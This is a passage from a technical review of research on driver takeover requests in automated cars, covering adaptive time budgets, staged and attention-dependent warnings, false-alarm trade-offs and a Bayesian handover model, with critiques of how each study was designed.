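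Timing is also a problem, because participants rated their spare capacity after the takeover, whereas a car has to choose the time budget before it issues the request. The car could try to estimate the rating. In a further model, traffic, the memory task and the 13 characteristics together explained 39% of the variation in spare capacity. Traffic mattered most, followed by how anxious people were about takeovers and how much they trusted the automation. A car could know these things in advance, but spare capacity is already a weak predictor, and a rough estimate of it would probably be weaker still. Liang suggests using eye movements or heart rate instead, once someone has established how closely they track spare capacity.

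Some earlier models look far more accurate because their task was easier. Pakdamanian and colleagues reported 93% accuracy in 2021, but their model only predicted whether a takeover would last under three seconds, three to seven seconds, or over seven. Takeover times within the middle group can differ by up to four seconds. Another model had a mean error of about half a second, but it predicted average takeover times, which vary less than individual ones.

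### What awareness and spare capacity each predict

Liang and colleagues also used situation awareness and spare capacity to predict how well the drivers handled the car and how they felt about it. The table shows how much each one reduced the error of predictions based on personal characteristics alone:

| Outcome predicted | Fall in error with awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
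| Time until the driver looked at the road | 9.7% | Not significant |
| Hardest steering | Not significant | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | Not significant | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13.1% |
| Driver's sense of risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Driver's satisfaction | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | Not significant | Not significant |

Awareness mainly helped predict quick, almost reflexive reactions, such as looking up or pressing the button for manual control. Spare capacity better predicted how drivers then drove and felt. Drivers with less of it braked, accelerated and steered more sharply, felt more at risk and were less satisfied. This makes sense because anyone who is alert can look up quickly, but changing lanes smoothly takes mental effort.

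The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the eye-tracking data used to measure awareness came from the 30 seconds before the request, while the data for spare capacity came from the takeover itself, up to the end of the lane change. Spare capacity may therefore be better at describing a good takeover than at predicting one. For example, a hesitant driver might look in the mirrors for a long time and then swerve, and the mirror checks would seem to predict the swerve even though both were part of the same difficult takeover. The largest improvement in the table has a similar weakness, because participants rated their capability and their satisfaction in the same questionnaire.

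Minimum time to collision was an exception, because personal characteristics alone predicted it about as well. Drivers who called their own takeover style reckless or angry tended to keep a *longer* time to collision, perhaps because they slowed down immediately without assessing the situation, like Anna in the earlier example. Awareness and spare capacity may have added little here mainly because a long time to collision doesn't always mean a good takeover.

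### The rule, worked for two drivers

Liang turns the prediction into a budget by adding a takeover buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer helps make up for errors in the prediction. Liang divides it into a safety part, which lasts until the driver has changed lanes or no longer needs to brake, and a comfort part, when the driver has nothing urgent left to do. After each takeover, the car would check how well it went and adjust later time budgets.

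According to Liang, buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best safety and comfort. The proposed buffer is a piecewise function, which means that different formulas apply over different ranges. Liang also calls it "saturated", which suggests that it levels off at some point. The example below simplifies the buffer to a constant 5.5 seconds.

Liang's linear model gives a takeover time of about 2 seconds for a driver with plenty of spare capacity (+3) and about 4 seconds for one who is overloaded (−3).

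| | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeover time | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Budget under the rule | 7.5 s | 9.5 s |
| Distance covered in that time at 100 km/h | 208 m | 264 m |
| Buffer under the rule | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Buffer with a fixed 7 seconds | 5.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Buffer with a fixed 10 seconds | 8.0 s | 6.0 s |

Suppose the prediction is wrong by one second, close to the model's mean error. If the slow driver needs 5 seconds, the budget is still 9.5 seconds and the buffer shrinks to 4.5. If that driver needs only 3 seconds, the buffer grows to 6.5 and the request comes 28 metres earlier than necessary. Liang regards the first error as worse, because underestimating the time can be dangerous, whereas overestimating it mostly reduces comfort and efficiency. A sensible design would therefore lean towards predicting too long a time.

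With errors this large, the rule may not work better than a generous fixed time budget. The two drivers in the table are extreme cases. Predictions from a model that explains 13% of the variation would typically differ from the average by only about half a second, so most drivers would get nearly the same budget. The ten seconds that Mercedes-Benz allows would already leave both drivers in the table at least six seconds to spare.

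An adaptive time budget would most help the slowest drivers, who need six or eight seconds before they touch the controls. Liang's line cannot identify them, because it predicts a takeover time of only about 4.2 seconds even for the lowest spare capacity in the data.

### Where the five to six seconds came from

Every driver in the Delft experiment had a time budget of seven seconds, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the takeover time. The drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds were the ones who took over in one to two seconds. They may have done well because they had more time left, because they were alert and capable, or because the road was empty. An experiment that gives every driver the same budget can't distinguish between these explanations.

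The problem is most serious for slow drivers, whom the rule is meant to help. Every driver who took four seconds to respond had three seconds left, so the experiment cannot show what such a driver would have done with 5.5 seconds left.

Liang also used the drivers' own answers about how much more or less time they wanted. The buffers they preferred were fairly stable across levels of traffic and versions of the memory task, which is a reason to keep the buffer roughly constant. But the drivers had experienced only one time budget, seven seconds, and imagining a different one is hard. The answer scale also let them ask for ten seconds less, which is more than they had been given.

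Liang derived the rule from the recorded drives and these stated preferences, but no participant then drove with the time budget they had asked for or received a request timed by the rule. A proper test would give the same drivers different budgets, including some chosen by the rule, and compare how well they drove.

Earlier research offers some independent support for the size of the buffer. Liang subtracted the takeover times in ten studies from the budgets those studies recommended and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, with a range of 3.9 to 11.9 seconds. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average may partly reflect which budgets the researchers tested.

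Li, Wang and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2021 by deliberately varying the buffer, giving drivers three, four, five and six seconds. All the takeovers succeeded, and drivers liked four seconds best, which is at least a second less than Liang's figure.

### Borrowing a budget from an earlier takeover

*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the car keep a library of past takeovers instead of using a general model of takeover time. The car would find a past takeover that resembled the present situation and give the driver the same amount of time. This four-step method is called case-based reasoning.

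First, the car retrieves similar cases. It compares the driver's gender, age, personality and trust in automation, what the driver is doing and for how long, the traffic, and the reason for the takeover. Each feature *j* gets a difference δ between 0 (identical) and 1 (as different as possible) and a weight *w* for its importance. The distance between two cases is the weighted average:

distance = Σ wⱼδⱼ / Σ wⱼ

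Suppose the car uses three equally weighted features. If the activity and the reason for the takeover match but the drivers' ages differ by 20 years on a 50-year scale, the age difference counts as 20 / 50, or 0.4, and the distance is (0 + 0 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.13.

Next, the car picks the similar case in which the driver performed best and reuses its budget. After the takeover, it checks measures such as takeover time, braking and minimum time to collision. If any of them falls outside the acceptable limits, it revises the budget:

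revised budget = reused budget + (observed takeover time − takeover time in the old case)

Finally, it stores the result for future use.

If the old case had a budget of 8 seconds and a takeover time of 2.5 seconds, and the new driver took 4 seconds to take over, the revised budget would be 8 + (4 − 2.5) = 9.5 seconds. This equals the new takeover time plus the old buffer of 5.5 seconds, so the revision follows the same logic as Liang's rule. The two approaches differ mainly in the source of their estimates.

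With the library, engineers can trace every budget to a real takeover, which is difficult with many machine-learning models. The library could also adapt to a driver who is always slow. But it adapts by correcting mistakes, so the driver who needed 9.5 seconds has already had to manage with 8. Some of the features may also be poor predictors of takeover time. In the Delft data, 13 personal characteristics, including age, gender and trust, explained only 1% of the variation.

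Choosing the past case with the best performance could also cause problems. A shorter takeover time counts as better performance, so the car may select cases with unusually quick drivers and give slower drivers the same time budgets.

The default is harder to defend. When the library contains nothing similar, the car defaults to four seconds, which Mostafavi and colleagues take from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping and call conservative. Liang's slow driver would need all four seconds to make the first deliberate input, and an unfamiliar situation is a reason to give the driver more time. Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating the framework in simulations and experiments, and have not published results that show whether it improves takeovers.

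### Planned handovers and requests in stages

Liang intends the adaptive budget for planned handovers, which are foreseeable well in advance, such as at the end of a stretch of motorway where the automation works, at roadworks or in severe weather. The rule cannot help when the car in front brakes suddenly or something falls into the lane. In those cases the distance to the hazard fixes the budget, even if the driver needs 9.5 seconds, so the car has to brake or stop by itself.

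Even a stationary obstacle can be too close when the car detects it to give the driver enough time to take over. At 120 km/h, giving the driver 9.5 seconds requires the car to recognise the problem about 317 metres away. Liang suggests that warnings from other vehicles or roadside equipment could let the car learn about problems from farther away.

The choice of scenario fits this restriction poorly, because a wreck seven seconds ahead is more like a sudden hazard than a planned handover. Liang describes the scenarios as not time-critical, but the review by Liang and colleagues classes a takeover as highly urgent if a collision is eight seconds away or less. People who see no emergency may take much longer to respond. Mostafavi and colleagues cite takeover times from about 2 to over 40 seconds, depending on the situation and the driver. Takeover times predicted from responses to wrecks could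 therefore be far too short for a motorway exit, although a slow response is also less dangerous there.

When a handover is planned, the car may not need to predict how long the driver will take to take over. It can announce the handover early, remind the driver later and tell them to take over only at the end. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 people approached motorway exits. Some requests came as a single message and others in three stages: information, a warning and then a command. The messages used speech, moving images or both.

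With the staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over faster, spent less time preparing and were more mentally ready. They also trusted the system more and reported a lower workload. Part of the benefit may come from the earlier notice rather than the stages, so a single message sent just as early might also have helped. Staged requests let slow drivers start preparing at the first message and quick ones finish what they are doing, without the car having to identify which drivers are slow.

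Performance improved most for women and for drivers who waited for the final command before starting to take over. The early messages apparently helped even drivers who seemed to ignore them.

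## Warnings that depend on where the driver's attention is

Staged requests are the same for every driver and leave each one to decide when to start preparing. A car that detected whether its driver was watching the road or typing could warn a distracted driver earlier or more strongly, or point out what the driver had missed. Some early research on this idea involved people who were still driving the car themselves.

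### When the expected warning does not come

A forward collision warning alerts drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle in front. Reinmüller's 2019 dissertation, *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance*, explains that an early or forceful warning helps distracted drivers, who react late, but annoys attentive drivers who have already seen the brake lights. Systems on the market usually compromise by warning late, when the time to collision is about 2.3 seconds. An adaptive system could instead give distracted drivers more help and attentive drivers less by changing the timing of the warning or the senses it appeals to.

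Reinmüller tested such warnings in three studies, using a test track and driving simulators:

| Study | What adapted | What Reinmüller examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generic warning signals, according to whether the driver was talking to a passenger | Reactions when the adaptation failed, and the effect of knowing how it worked |
| 2 | The sensory channels of a collision warning, according to distraction | Reactions to failures when a simulated collision was imminent |
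| 3 | A collision warning linked to software that detected distraction in real time | Riskier driving and greater involvement in other tasks |

Drivers generally accepted the adaptive warnings, which showed potential to offset some effects of distraction. But drivers who knew how the adaptation worked came to rely on it, and when it failed to provide the strong support they expected, they performed clearly worse and less safely.

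A fixed warning cannot fail in this way, because drivers have no reason to expect anything stronger. Suppose that a strong warning makes a distracted driver react half a second sooner than a fixed one would, but that a driver who expects it and gets a weak one reacts a full second later. If the car overlooks a fraction *m* of distracted drivers, the average gain in seconds is

0.5(1 − m) − m,

which is positive only if *m* is less than a third. These numbers are invented, and even a positive average could hide a few very late reactions that cause most of the crashes. Missed distractions are also likely to be common. A camera can see a driver looking at a phone, but it has more trouble with one who is looking at the road and thinking about an argument, and Reinmüller cites evidence that both kinds of distraction delay reactions.

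Study 3 examined whether drivers took more risks or put more effort into other tasks because they felt protected. Reinmüller emphasises that merely expecting to use the adaptive warning could make people drive worse. This problem is separate from increased distraction and could arise before the system issued any alert.

These results are a reason for caution with takeover requests too. A driver who is reading under conditional automation relies completely on the request, so a weak request from a car that has misjudged the driver's attention could do more harm than a weak collision warning to someone already holding the wheel.

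### Choosing when and where to show the request

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to takeovers in *Your Interface, Your Control*. They ran two simulator studies at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) to work out how a takeover request should change with the driver and the road. Participants typed text or searched for items on a screen while the car drove itself through the countryside or a town. Only some of the requests concerned a hazard.

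One study, with 37 participants, compared time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The other, with 29, compared showing the visual message on a head-up display, in the driver's line of sight to the road, with showing it on a head-down display, a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. A head-up display lets the driver read the message and see the road together, but someone bent over a phone may not notice anything on the windscreen.

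Gomaa and colleagues timed how long participants took to press a button on the steering wheel that gave them control. They also recorded driving performance, eye movements, ratings of workload and electrical activity in the brain, which can reflect mental effort. They then used statistical tests and a method that groups similar cases to look for the best settings. These depended on the surroundings, the other task and the reason for the takeover:

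| Situation | Suggested request |
|---|---|
| Complex surroundings, no hazard | Longer time budget, head-up display |
| Simple surroundings, hazard | Shorter time budget, head-down display |
| Complex surroundings at high speed, driver searching a screen | Head-up display |
| Heavy traffic at any speed | Longer time budget |

Gomaa and colleagues inferred these rules from the recorded data, and no driver used a car that followed them. They also varied timing and display in separate studies, so they did not test the recommended pairs. A live trial would need new drivers, because rules fitted to one group's results will look good when checked against those same results.

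The advice on hazards is the hardest to accept. A long warning may add little if drivers can see and understand the hazard at once. But a driver who is looking at a phone has to look up first, and Liang found that people tend to brake and steer too hard when they have little time to take over.

A more urgent takeover request can also backfire. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers responded quickly to urgent cues on straight roads but, on bends, responded more slowly to them than to non-urgent cues. A car that raised the volume based only on driver distraction would not account for this effect of the road.

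### How much the situation matters

If the road can matter this much, a car may gain more from identifying the hazard than from monitoring the driver. *When Context Dominates*, a study from Villanova University, examined both factors. Its 38 participants, whose average age was 28, each faced two hazards in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian unexpectedly entered the road and stopped there, and in the other, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each takeover request, the driver had no other task, held a conversation or did an auditory memory task.

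The researchers measured how long drivers took from their first control input until they had stopped or got past the hazard. This differs from takeover time, which ends at the first input. The averages estimated by their statistical model were:

| Hazard | No task | Conversation | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 15.1 s | 14.6 s | 15.1 s |
| Crash | 8.6 s | 7.7 s | 9.0 s |

The hazard made a difference of more than six seconds, while the tasks had no significant effect. Drivers also braked harder and varied their speed more for the pedestrian. The researchers suggest that a car should classify the hazard and give earlier or more urgent alerts for pedestrians.

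The comparison exaggerates the effect of the hazard to an unknown extent. Drivers always met the pedestrian first and the crash second, so they may have been better prepared for the crash. A moving pedestrian can also take longer to deal with, however well the driver reacts. The experiment also measured the effect of distraction too imprecisely to rule out one large enough to matter. For the pedestrian, the 95% confidence interval ranged from conversation shortening the manoeuvre by 2.8 seconds to conversation lengthening it by 2.0 seconds. The experiment could easily have missed a one-second delay, and an alert that saved a distracted driver that much time would be valuable.

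Wrist sensors recorded sweat responses and heartbeats, and light sensors on the forehead tracked blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Surprisingly, drivers doing the memory task had fewer sweat responses before the pedestrian event than drivers with nothing else to do, averaging about two compared with five. They also rated their workload as lower. Heartbeat variation did not differ reliably overall between tasks or hazards.

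The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself demanding, and that a light task may give the mind something to focus on. They also suggest that drivers may have neglected the assigned task and watched the road instead. Either explanation would be a problem for an adaptive alert. A car that treated every sign of effort as distraction might have judged the undistracted drivers to be the least ready.

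The researchers tested whether the hazard and the assigned task changed drivers' bodily signals and their driving, and the hazard "dominated" the task. They had also set out to test whether bodily signals predict how a takeover will go, but none of the models they report uses a signal this way. They did not test whether the situation predicts takeovers better than the driver's state does, although the title suggests this.

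*Steering through Time*, a companion paper by Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026), reports the same drivers' eye movements. The drivers' eyes rested on each point for less time during conversations than during the memory task or with no task, whichever hazard followed. This may mean that their attention was more fragmented. Yet conversation made no significant difference to takeover time when the hazard was the same. The only significant differences were between pedestrian and crash conditions.

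Hakiminejad and colleagues write that conversation generally delayed responses, but their tests don't support a claim that strong. A more cautious reading is that conversation changed where drivers looked without detectably affecting their takeovers. An alert triggered by this gaze pattern would have singled out drivers who were talking but were not measurably slower to respond.

Gaze may still be useful. The researchers averaged how long drivers' eyes rested on anything in view, without separating the road from the dashboard. Both tasks also left drivers free to look ahead, unlike reading or typing. In the Delft experiment, eye-tracking measures helped predict how soon drivers looked at the road. The case is stronger for using a camera to detect that a driver is looking at a phone than for using one to infer the driver's thoughts from the rhythm of their glances.

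### Vibrations that describe the road

Another approach is to give distracted drivers some awareness of the road before any takeover, without making them stop what they are doing. Pandey (2021) tried this through touch in *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University dissertation. The approach draws on multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. A driver playing a game is using the eyes and perhaps the ears, which leaves the skin free. Pandey also wanted a signal that drivers would not mistake for a takeover request, which often combines several senses.

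Pandey designed vibration patterns with names such as "jackhammer", "heartbeat" and "oncoming", and first tested whether people could tell them apart. In the main experiment, participants played *Fruit Ninja*, a touchscreen fruit-slicing game, while a simulated car drove itself through five road and traffic scenarios. Only one of the two groups received vibrations about the scenarios. Pandey then asked participants questions about all three parts of situation awareness. The timing of the questions also varied between groups.

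Participants who received the vibrations answered more questions correctly and looked up at the road fewer times. They played the game about as well as the others and did not find the vibrations disruptive.

The fall in glances suggests that the vibrations gave people information they would otherwise have had to look for. This could be the system's main benefit, but it could instead be its main danger, because a small set of vibration patterns can describe only the situations that its designer anticipated. A driver who trusts the vibrations will glance less often and might miss a ladder on the road or a motorcyclist between lanes.

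Correct answers may also overstate what participants knew. Someone who has learned that one pattern means roadworks can identify roadworks, and even predict that traffic will slow, without knowing where any car is. The simulated car had Level 4 automation, which can handle its own failures within set limits. The dissertation includes measures of answers, glances, game scores and satisfaction, but not of takeovers, so it is still unknown whether this kind of awareness makes a takeover faster or safer.

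The vibrations adapted to the road and not to the driver, so the car did not have to detect whether the driver was paying attention. But drivers who were already watching the road would feel them too, and after a few weeks might find it tiresome to be alerted to things they could already see.

### Leading the eyes to the hazard

A driver who looks up after a takeover request still has to find the problem. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes a system that would guide the driver's eyes to it. The paper addresses objects that the car detects but cannot identify, and target fixation, in which a person focuses on one thing and misses everything else. A driver staring at an object in the lane may miss an escape route or even steer towards the object.

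Their method would work like this:

1. Software notices an object that the car cannot identify and passes on its position. Shleibik and colleagues assume that suitable detection software already exists.
2. A second program produces a saliency map, which scores each part of the scene by how much it deserves attention. It uses the position of the hazard to favour things that could affect the driver's decision, such as a car in the lane the driver might move into.
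3. The system picks the places with high scores as stops on the way to the hazard.
4. A camera facing the driver follows the eyes and estimates where they are resting.
5. The system plots a path from that point, through the stops, to the hazard.
6. A head-up display shows markers along the path. In the team's earlier work with a robot and an augmented-reality headset, the marker moved on when the user's gaze reached it, and they plan something similar here.
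7. If the danger grows, the markers change colour or pulse, and gentle tones give way to urgent beeps.

The system would adapt to where the driver is looking as well as to whether they are watching the road. Two drivers facing the same obstacle could see different paths, one starting at the left mirror and the other at the centre of the dashboard.

Shleibik and colleagues present the method as a concept and have not tested it on drivers. They plan to build a prototype and test it in a simulator in future work.

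A test would have to measure whether guiding the driver's gaze to the hazard in stages is worth the extra time. If the path has two stops before the hazard and each of the three looks takes half a second, the sequence takes 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 42 metres. That delay may be worthwhile when the driver has ten seconds and needs to change lanes. With three seconds left, showing the hazard first would probably be better.

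Markers on the windscreen can't guide the eyes of a driver who is looking at a phone, so a sound would have to make the driver look up first. Drivers could also fixate on the markers themselves. Shleibik and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Einhäuser and colleagues whose title states that highly salient visual alerts can lengthen reaction times.

### An adaptive request against a fixed one

No published experiment appears to have compared crashes or safety margins between takeover requests driven by live sensing of the driver's attention and well-designed fixed requests. The closest work is a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo in Canada, *Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request* (Umpaipant, 2024). *When Context Dominates* mentions alerts that adapt to the driver's cognitive state and improve takeovers, citing an article by Umpaipant and colleagues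 that apparently describes the same research as the thesis.

Umpaipant put 41 people in a simulator built around the cockpit of a real car. The car steered itself along a motorway at 110 to 120 km/h under partial automation but could not avoid a collision by itself. Each person made four drives, with a different hazard in each: roadworks, an animal ahead in fog, a lorry cutting in, and stopped vehicles pulling out from the roadside. In the last two drives, participants also typed words on a phone.

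The mild alert was a half-second sound with the message "STAY VIGILANT!" and a note that a takeover might be needed. The strong alert lasted 1.2 seconds, was slightly louder and displayed "TAKE CONTROL!" People in the adaptive group received the mild alert when they had no task and the strong one when they were typing. Everyone else received only the mild alert or only the strong one.

Umpaipant matched the alert to the task assigned to the driver, so the experiment tested adaptation as if a sensor had detected that task without error. Real sensors did less well; for example, Umpaipant discarded all the heart-rate data from the takeovers because wrist movement had made the readings unreliable.

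Averaged over all the drives, response times did not differ significantly between the group with adaptive alerts and the group with fixed ones. The abstract states that adaptive alerts cut response times by about 1.75 seconds compared with fixed ones, but the results chapter shows that this figure compares the adaptive group with itself. That group responded 1.75 seconds faster when typing and given the strong alert than when they had no task and got the mild one, and by then they had also had two drives' practice. The fixed group improved by only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which was not statistically significant, but the adaptive group's bigger improvement could simply reflect a slower start.

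The table shows the average takeover times for three of the hazards. It omits the roadworks because most drivers saw them and took over before the alert.

| Hazard | Task | Adaptive | Always mild | Always strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in fog | None | 5.29 s | 3.98 s | 4.27 s |
| Animal in fog | Typing | 3.35 s | 4.60 s | 4.58 s |
| Lorry cutting in | None | 1.79 s | 1.83 s | 2.30 s |
| Lorry cutting in | Typing | 2.22 s | 1.82 s | 2.11 s |
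| Vehicles pulling out | None | 4.62 s | 4.50 s | 4.08 s |
| Vehicles pulling out | Typing | 3.22 s | 2.33 s | 2.16 s |

In the typing rows, the adaptive and always-strong groups were doing the same task and hearing the same alert. The adaptive group was 1.2 seconds faster for the animal but 1.1 seconds slower for the vehicles pulling out. Hearing mild alerts earlier might have affected the adaptive group, but it is hard to see why that would help with one hazard and hurt with the other. Chance is a likelier explanation, since the 96 takeovers in the table average only about five per cell.

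Six takeovers ended in a collision, five of them in the adaptive group. If both groups had been the same size and equally likely to crash, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 22% of the time. Four of the five collisions followed the mild alert, which told drivers to be vigilant when they needed to act within a few seconds. That wording may have contributed, although nobody in the always-mild group crashed.

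The safety margins do not clearly favour either design. For the three hazards in the table, the groups did not differ significantly in how close they came to whatever was in front. According to the statistical table, they did differ at the roadworks, but so many people had already taken over there that the alert is unlikely to explain the difference.

This adaptive design gave distracted drivers the same alert as the always-strong design, so its potential advantages were bothering attentive drivers less and making the strong alert stand out more by using it less often. Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale showed neither advantage. When drivers had no other task, the adaptive group rated the annoyance of its mild alert at 2.14, while the always-strong group rated the strong alert at 1.38. The strong alert's ability to get attention during typing was rated 4.28 by the adaptive group and 4.38 by the always-strong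 group. The adaptive group was also significantly less confident overall, although the abstract associates adaptive alerts with higher confidence.

Participants heard only four alerts, so the strong one had little time to become irritating. A gentler alert for attentive drivers might be more useful over months of commuting, when a driver could hear hundreds of alerts.

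## When a warning is worth giving: false alarms and expected cost

Over months of commuting, drivers learn how often an alert matters. If most alerts are unnecessary, drivers may start ignoring them, however well the designers chose the volume and wording. Designers therefore have to decide how likely it must be that a driver is unready before the car gives an alert.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

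A driver monitoring system cannot observe readiness directly. It combines the signs it detects into a score, and the car gives an alert when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory, which describes how people and machines pick out a signal from noise, names the four possible results:

| | Driver is unready | Driver is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Car gives an alert | Hit | False alarm |
| Car stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

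Lowering the warning threshold catches more lapses but also produces more false alarms. Only a more accurate detector can reduce both missed lapses and false alarms.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time to respond, but also leaves more time for the hazard to disappear by itself.

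### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a car checks its driver 10,000 times and the driver is dangerously inattentive in 10 of those intervals. The detector catches 95% of the lapses and wrongly flags 2% of the other intervals, which sounds accurate. The results are:

- True alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Only 4.5% of the alerts are true (9.5 of about 209). If each interval lasts ten seconds, the driver hears a false alarm about every eight minutes and a true alert about every three hours.

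The cause is the low base rate of lapses. Safe intervals are so much more common than dangerous ones that wrongly flagging a small percentage of them produces more false alerts than true ones, even if the detector catches nearly every lapse. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, where even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate can give alerts that seldom precede a real collision. For half the alerts in the example to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one safe interval in a thousand.

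Real collision warnings can be much less frequent than this. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 people drove 49,000 miles with a warning system switched on. It gave about one warning per 100 miles, and 0.45 false alarms over the same distance. But collision warnings depend on measurable things such as distance and closing speed, while an attention reminder depends on inferring the driver's mental state.

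### The cost of warning and of staying silent

An alert that is usually false may still be worth giving if it sometimes prevents a crash. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is unready, *B* the harm averted by warning an unready driver, and *C* the cost of warning a ready one. Warning has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the car should warn when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

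which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* set at 100, the threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm as follows:

| Cost of a false alarm (*C*) | Warn when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50% |

The alerts in the example, which are true 4.5% of the time, are therefore worth giving on average if *C* is 1 but not if it is 10. They avert 950 units of harm, while the false alarms cause 200 units if *C* is 1 and about 2,000 if it is 10.

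*C* includes the immediate disturbance from a false alarm. In *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, a simulator study, over two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, and about 6% braked. Most false alarms therefore do little immediate harm, although sudden braking could be dangerous with another car close behind.

False alarms also do delayed harm by causing alarm fatigue. Suppose that each false alarm makes the driver two percentage points less likely to heed the next true alert. Heeding that alert would avert 100 units of harm, so the expected loss is 2, which raises *C* from 1 to 3 and the threshold from 1% to 2.9%. The effect accumulates. The driver in the example hears about 21 false alarms for every true alert and becomes 42 points less likely to respond to it, which reduces the system's net benefit from about 750 to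 350. A driver annoyed enough to switch the alerts off loses the benefit of all later ones.

### What knowing more about the driver is worth

Better information can reduce false alarms without sacrificing many hits. Suppose that 8 of the 10 lapses occur in the 1,000 intervals when the driver is looking down, and that the car gives alerts only in those intervals. With the same detector and the same error rates, the results would be:

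| When the car may give an alert | True alerts | False alarms | Net benefit if *C* = 1 | Net benefit if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 9.5 | 200 | 750 | −1,050 |
| Only when the driver is looking down | 7.6 | 20 | 740 | 560 |

With the restriction, 28% of alerts are true. The car misses two more lapses, so the restriction is slightly harmful when false alarms have minor consequences, but it makes an otherwise harmful system useful when the consequences are serious. Adaptive alerts are therefore most valuable to drivers whom false alarms would annoy or distract.

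The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, published a plan to use such information in collision warnings. The system could delay or soften warnings for attentive drivers, and leave out the sound when the driver is about to overtake and the next lane is clear.

### A car that updates its beliefs

The cost rule needs a value for *p*, which changes from moment to moment. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes a Bayesian method for estimating *p* and deciding who should drive in Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Bayesian methods use new evidence to update an earlier probability.

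The driver's true state is hidden, so the car works from signs such as blinking. In the researchers' simulation, an alert driver on a clear road has a 15% chance of being distracted one step later. The sensor reports one of three blink levels, and the highest occurs 70% of the time when the driver is distracted and 10% of the time when the driver is aware. If the car was sure that the driver was alert and then detects the highest level, the probability of distraction becomes

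(0.15 × 0.7) / (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 0.55.

A second high reading raises it to 0.91, partly because the model assumes that a distracted driver on a clear road usually stays distracted. A low second reading would reduce it to 0.17. It therefore takes two high readings in a row to be nearly sure that the driver is distracted.

The car uses these estimates in a repeating cycle:

1. It forecasts the road and the driver's state a few steps ahead.
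2. It warns the driver if it will probably leave the conditions it can handle, if the driver is probably in a bad state, or if something unexpected happens. Each kind of warning has a standard and a critical level.
3. If it is very likely to leave those conditions, it compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving. Utility is a score that combines goals such as safety, comfort and travel time.
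4. If manual driving scores at least as well, the car issues a takeover request. Otherwise, it makes an emergency stop.
5. After a takeover, it compares the driver's performance with its prediction and becomes more cautious with drivers who do worse than expected.

Step 3 extends the cost rule by comparing how well this driver, in this state, would perform with how well the automation would. The driver may not do better, even when the automation is performing poorly.

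Ríos Insua and colleagues tested a simplified version in a computer simulation with no human participants. A car moved along a single lane where it could meet rocks and puddles. Hitting a rock cost 100 points and skidding cost 10, while speed and time under automation earned fractions of a point. When the car wanted to hand over control, its action depended on the probability that the driver was distracted:

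| Probability of distraction | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Hands over without an additional alarm |
| 50% to 90% | Sounds a warning but still hands over |
| Above 90% | Sounds an emergency alarm and keeps control |

Over 1,000 simulated journeys, the car drove itself most of the time, and every crash happened with a distracted driver in control. Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute the accidents to human error rather than the automation. This understates the controller's role, because it handed control to drivers whose estimated probability of being distracted was as high as 90%. The automation also had an easier task, because its sensors always detected rocks three cells ahead.

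When the researchers made the car slower to consider a handover and quicker to take back control, there were far fewer crashes and skids. As puddles became more common, the car requested takeovers more often and its average score fell. With more puddles still, the score recovered because the car more often kept control instead of handing over. Ríos Insua and colleagues call it a fundamental dilemma that the car needs a human most in risky situations, when handing over to a distracted one could be catastrophic.

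They chose the warning thresholds by hand and suggest optimising them in future. For warnings about the driver's state, they describe 50% as a natural value because above it a bad state is more likely than a good one. Under the cost rule, however, a 50% threshold makes sense only if a needless warning is as bad as the harm a useful one prevents. The simulation's 90% threshold for its distraction alarm implies that a needless warning is nine times as bad as that harm. This is hard to justify for someone driving manually, though distraction matters less while the automation is working well.

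The simulation also left out the main difficulties with alerts. The simulated driver's attention responded to rocks and puddles but not to warnings, so the alerts could neither help nor cause fatigue. The car was given the true probabilities linking blinks to distraction, which a real car would have to estimate. On a long clear road, the simulated driver would be distracted about 75% of the time, so the test avoided the low base rate that makes most real alerts false.

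### Drivers who do not weigh the odds

In Ríos Insua and colleagues' simulation, a driver who takes control chooses the speed with the best expected result, given what they can see. Distraction limits the driver's information and delays their actions, but they still choose rationally.

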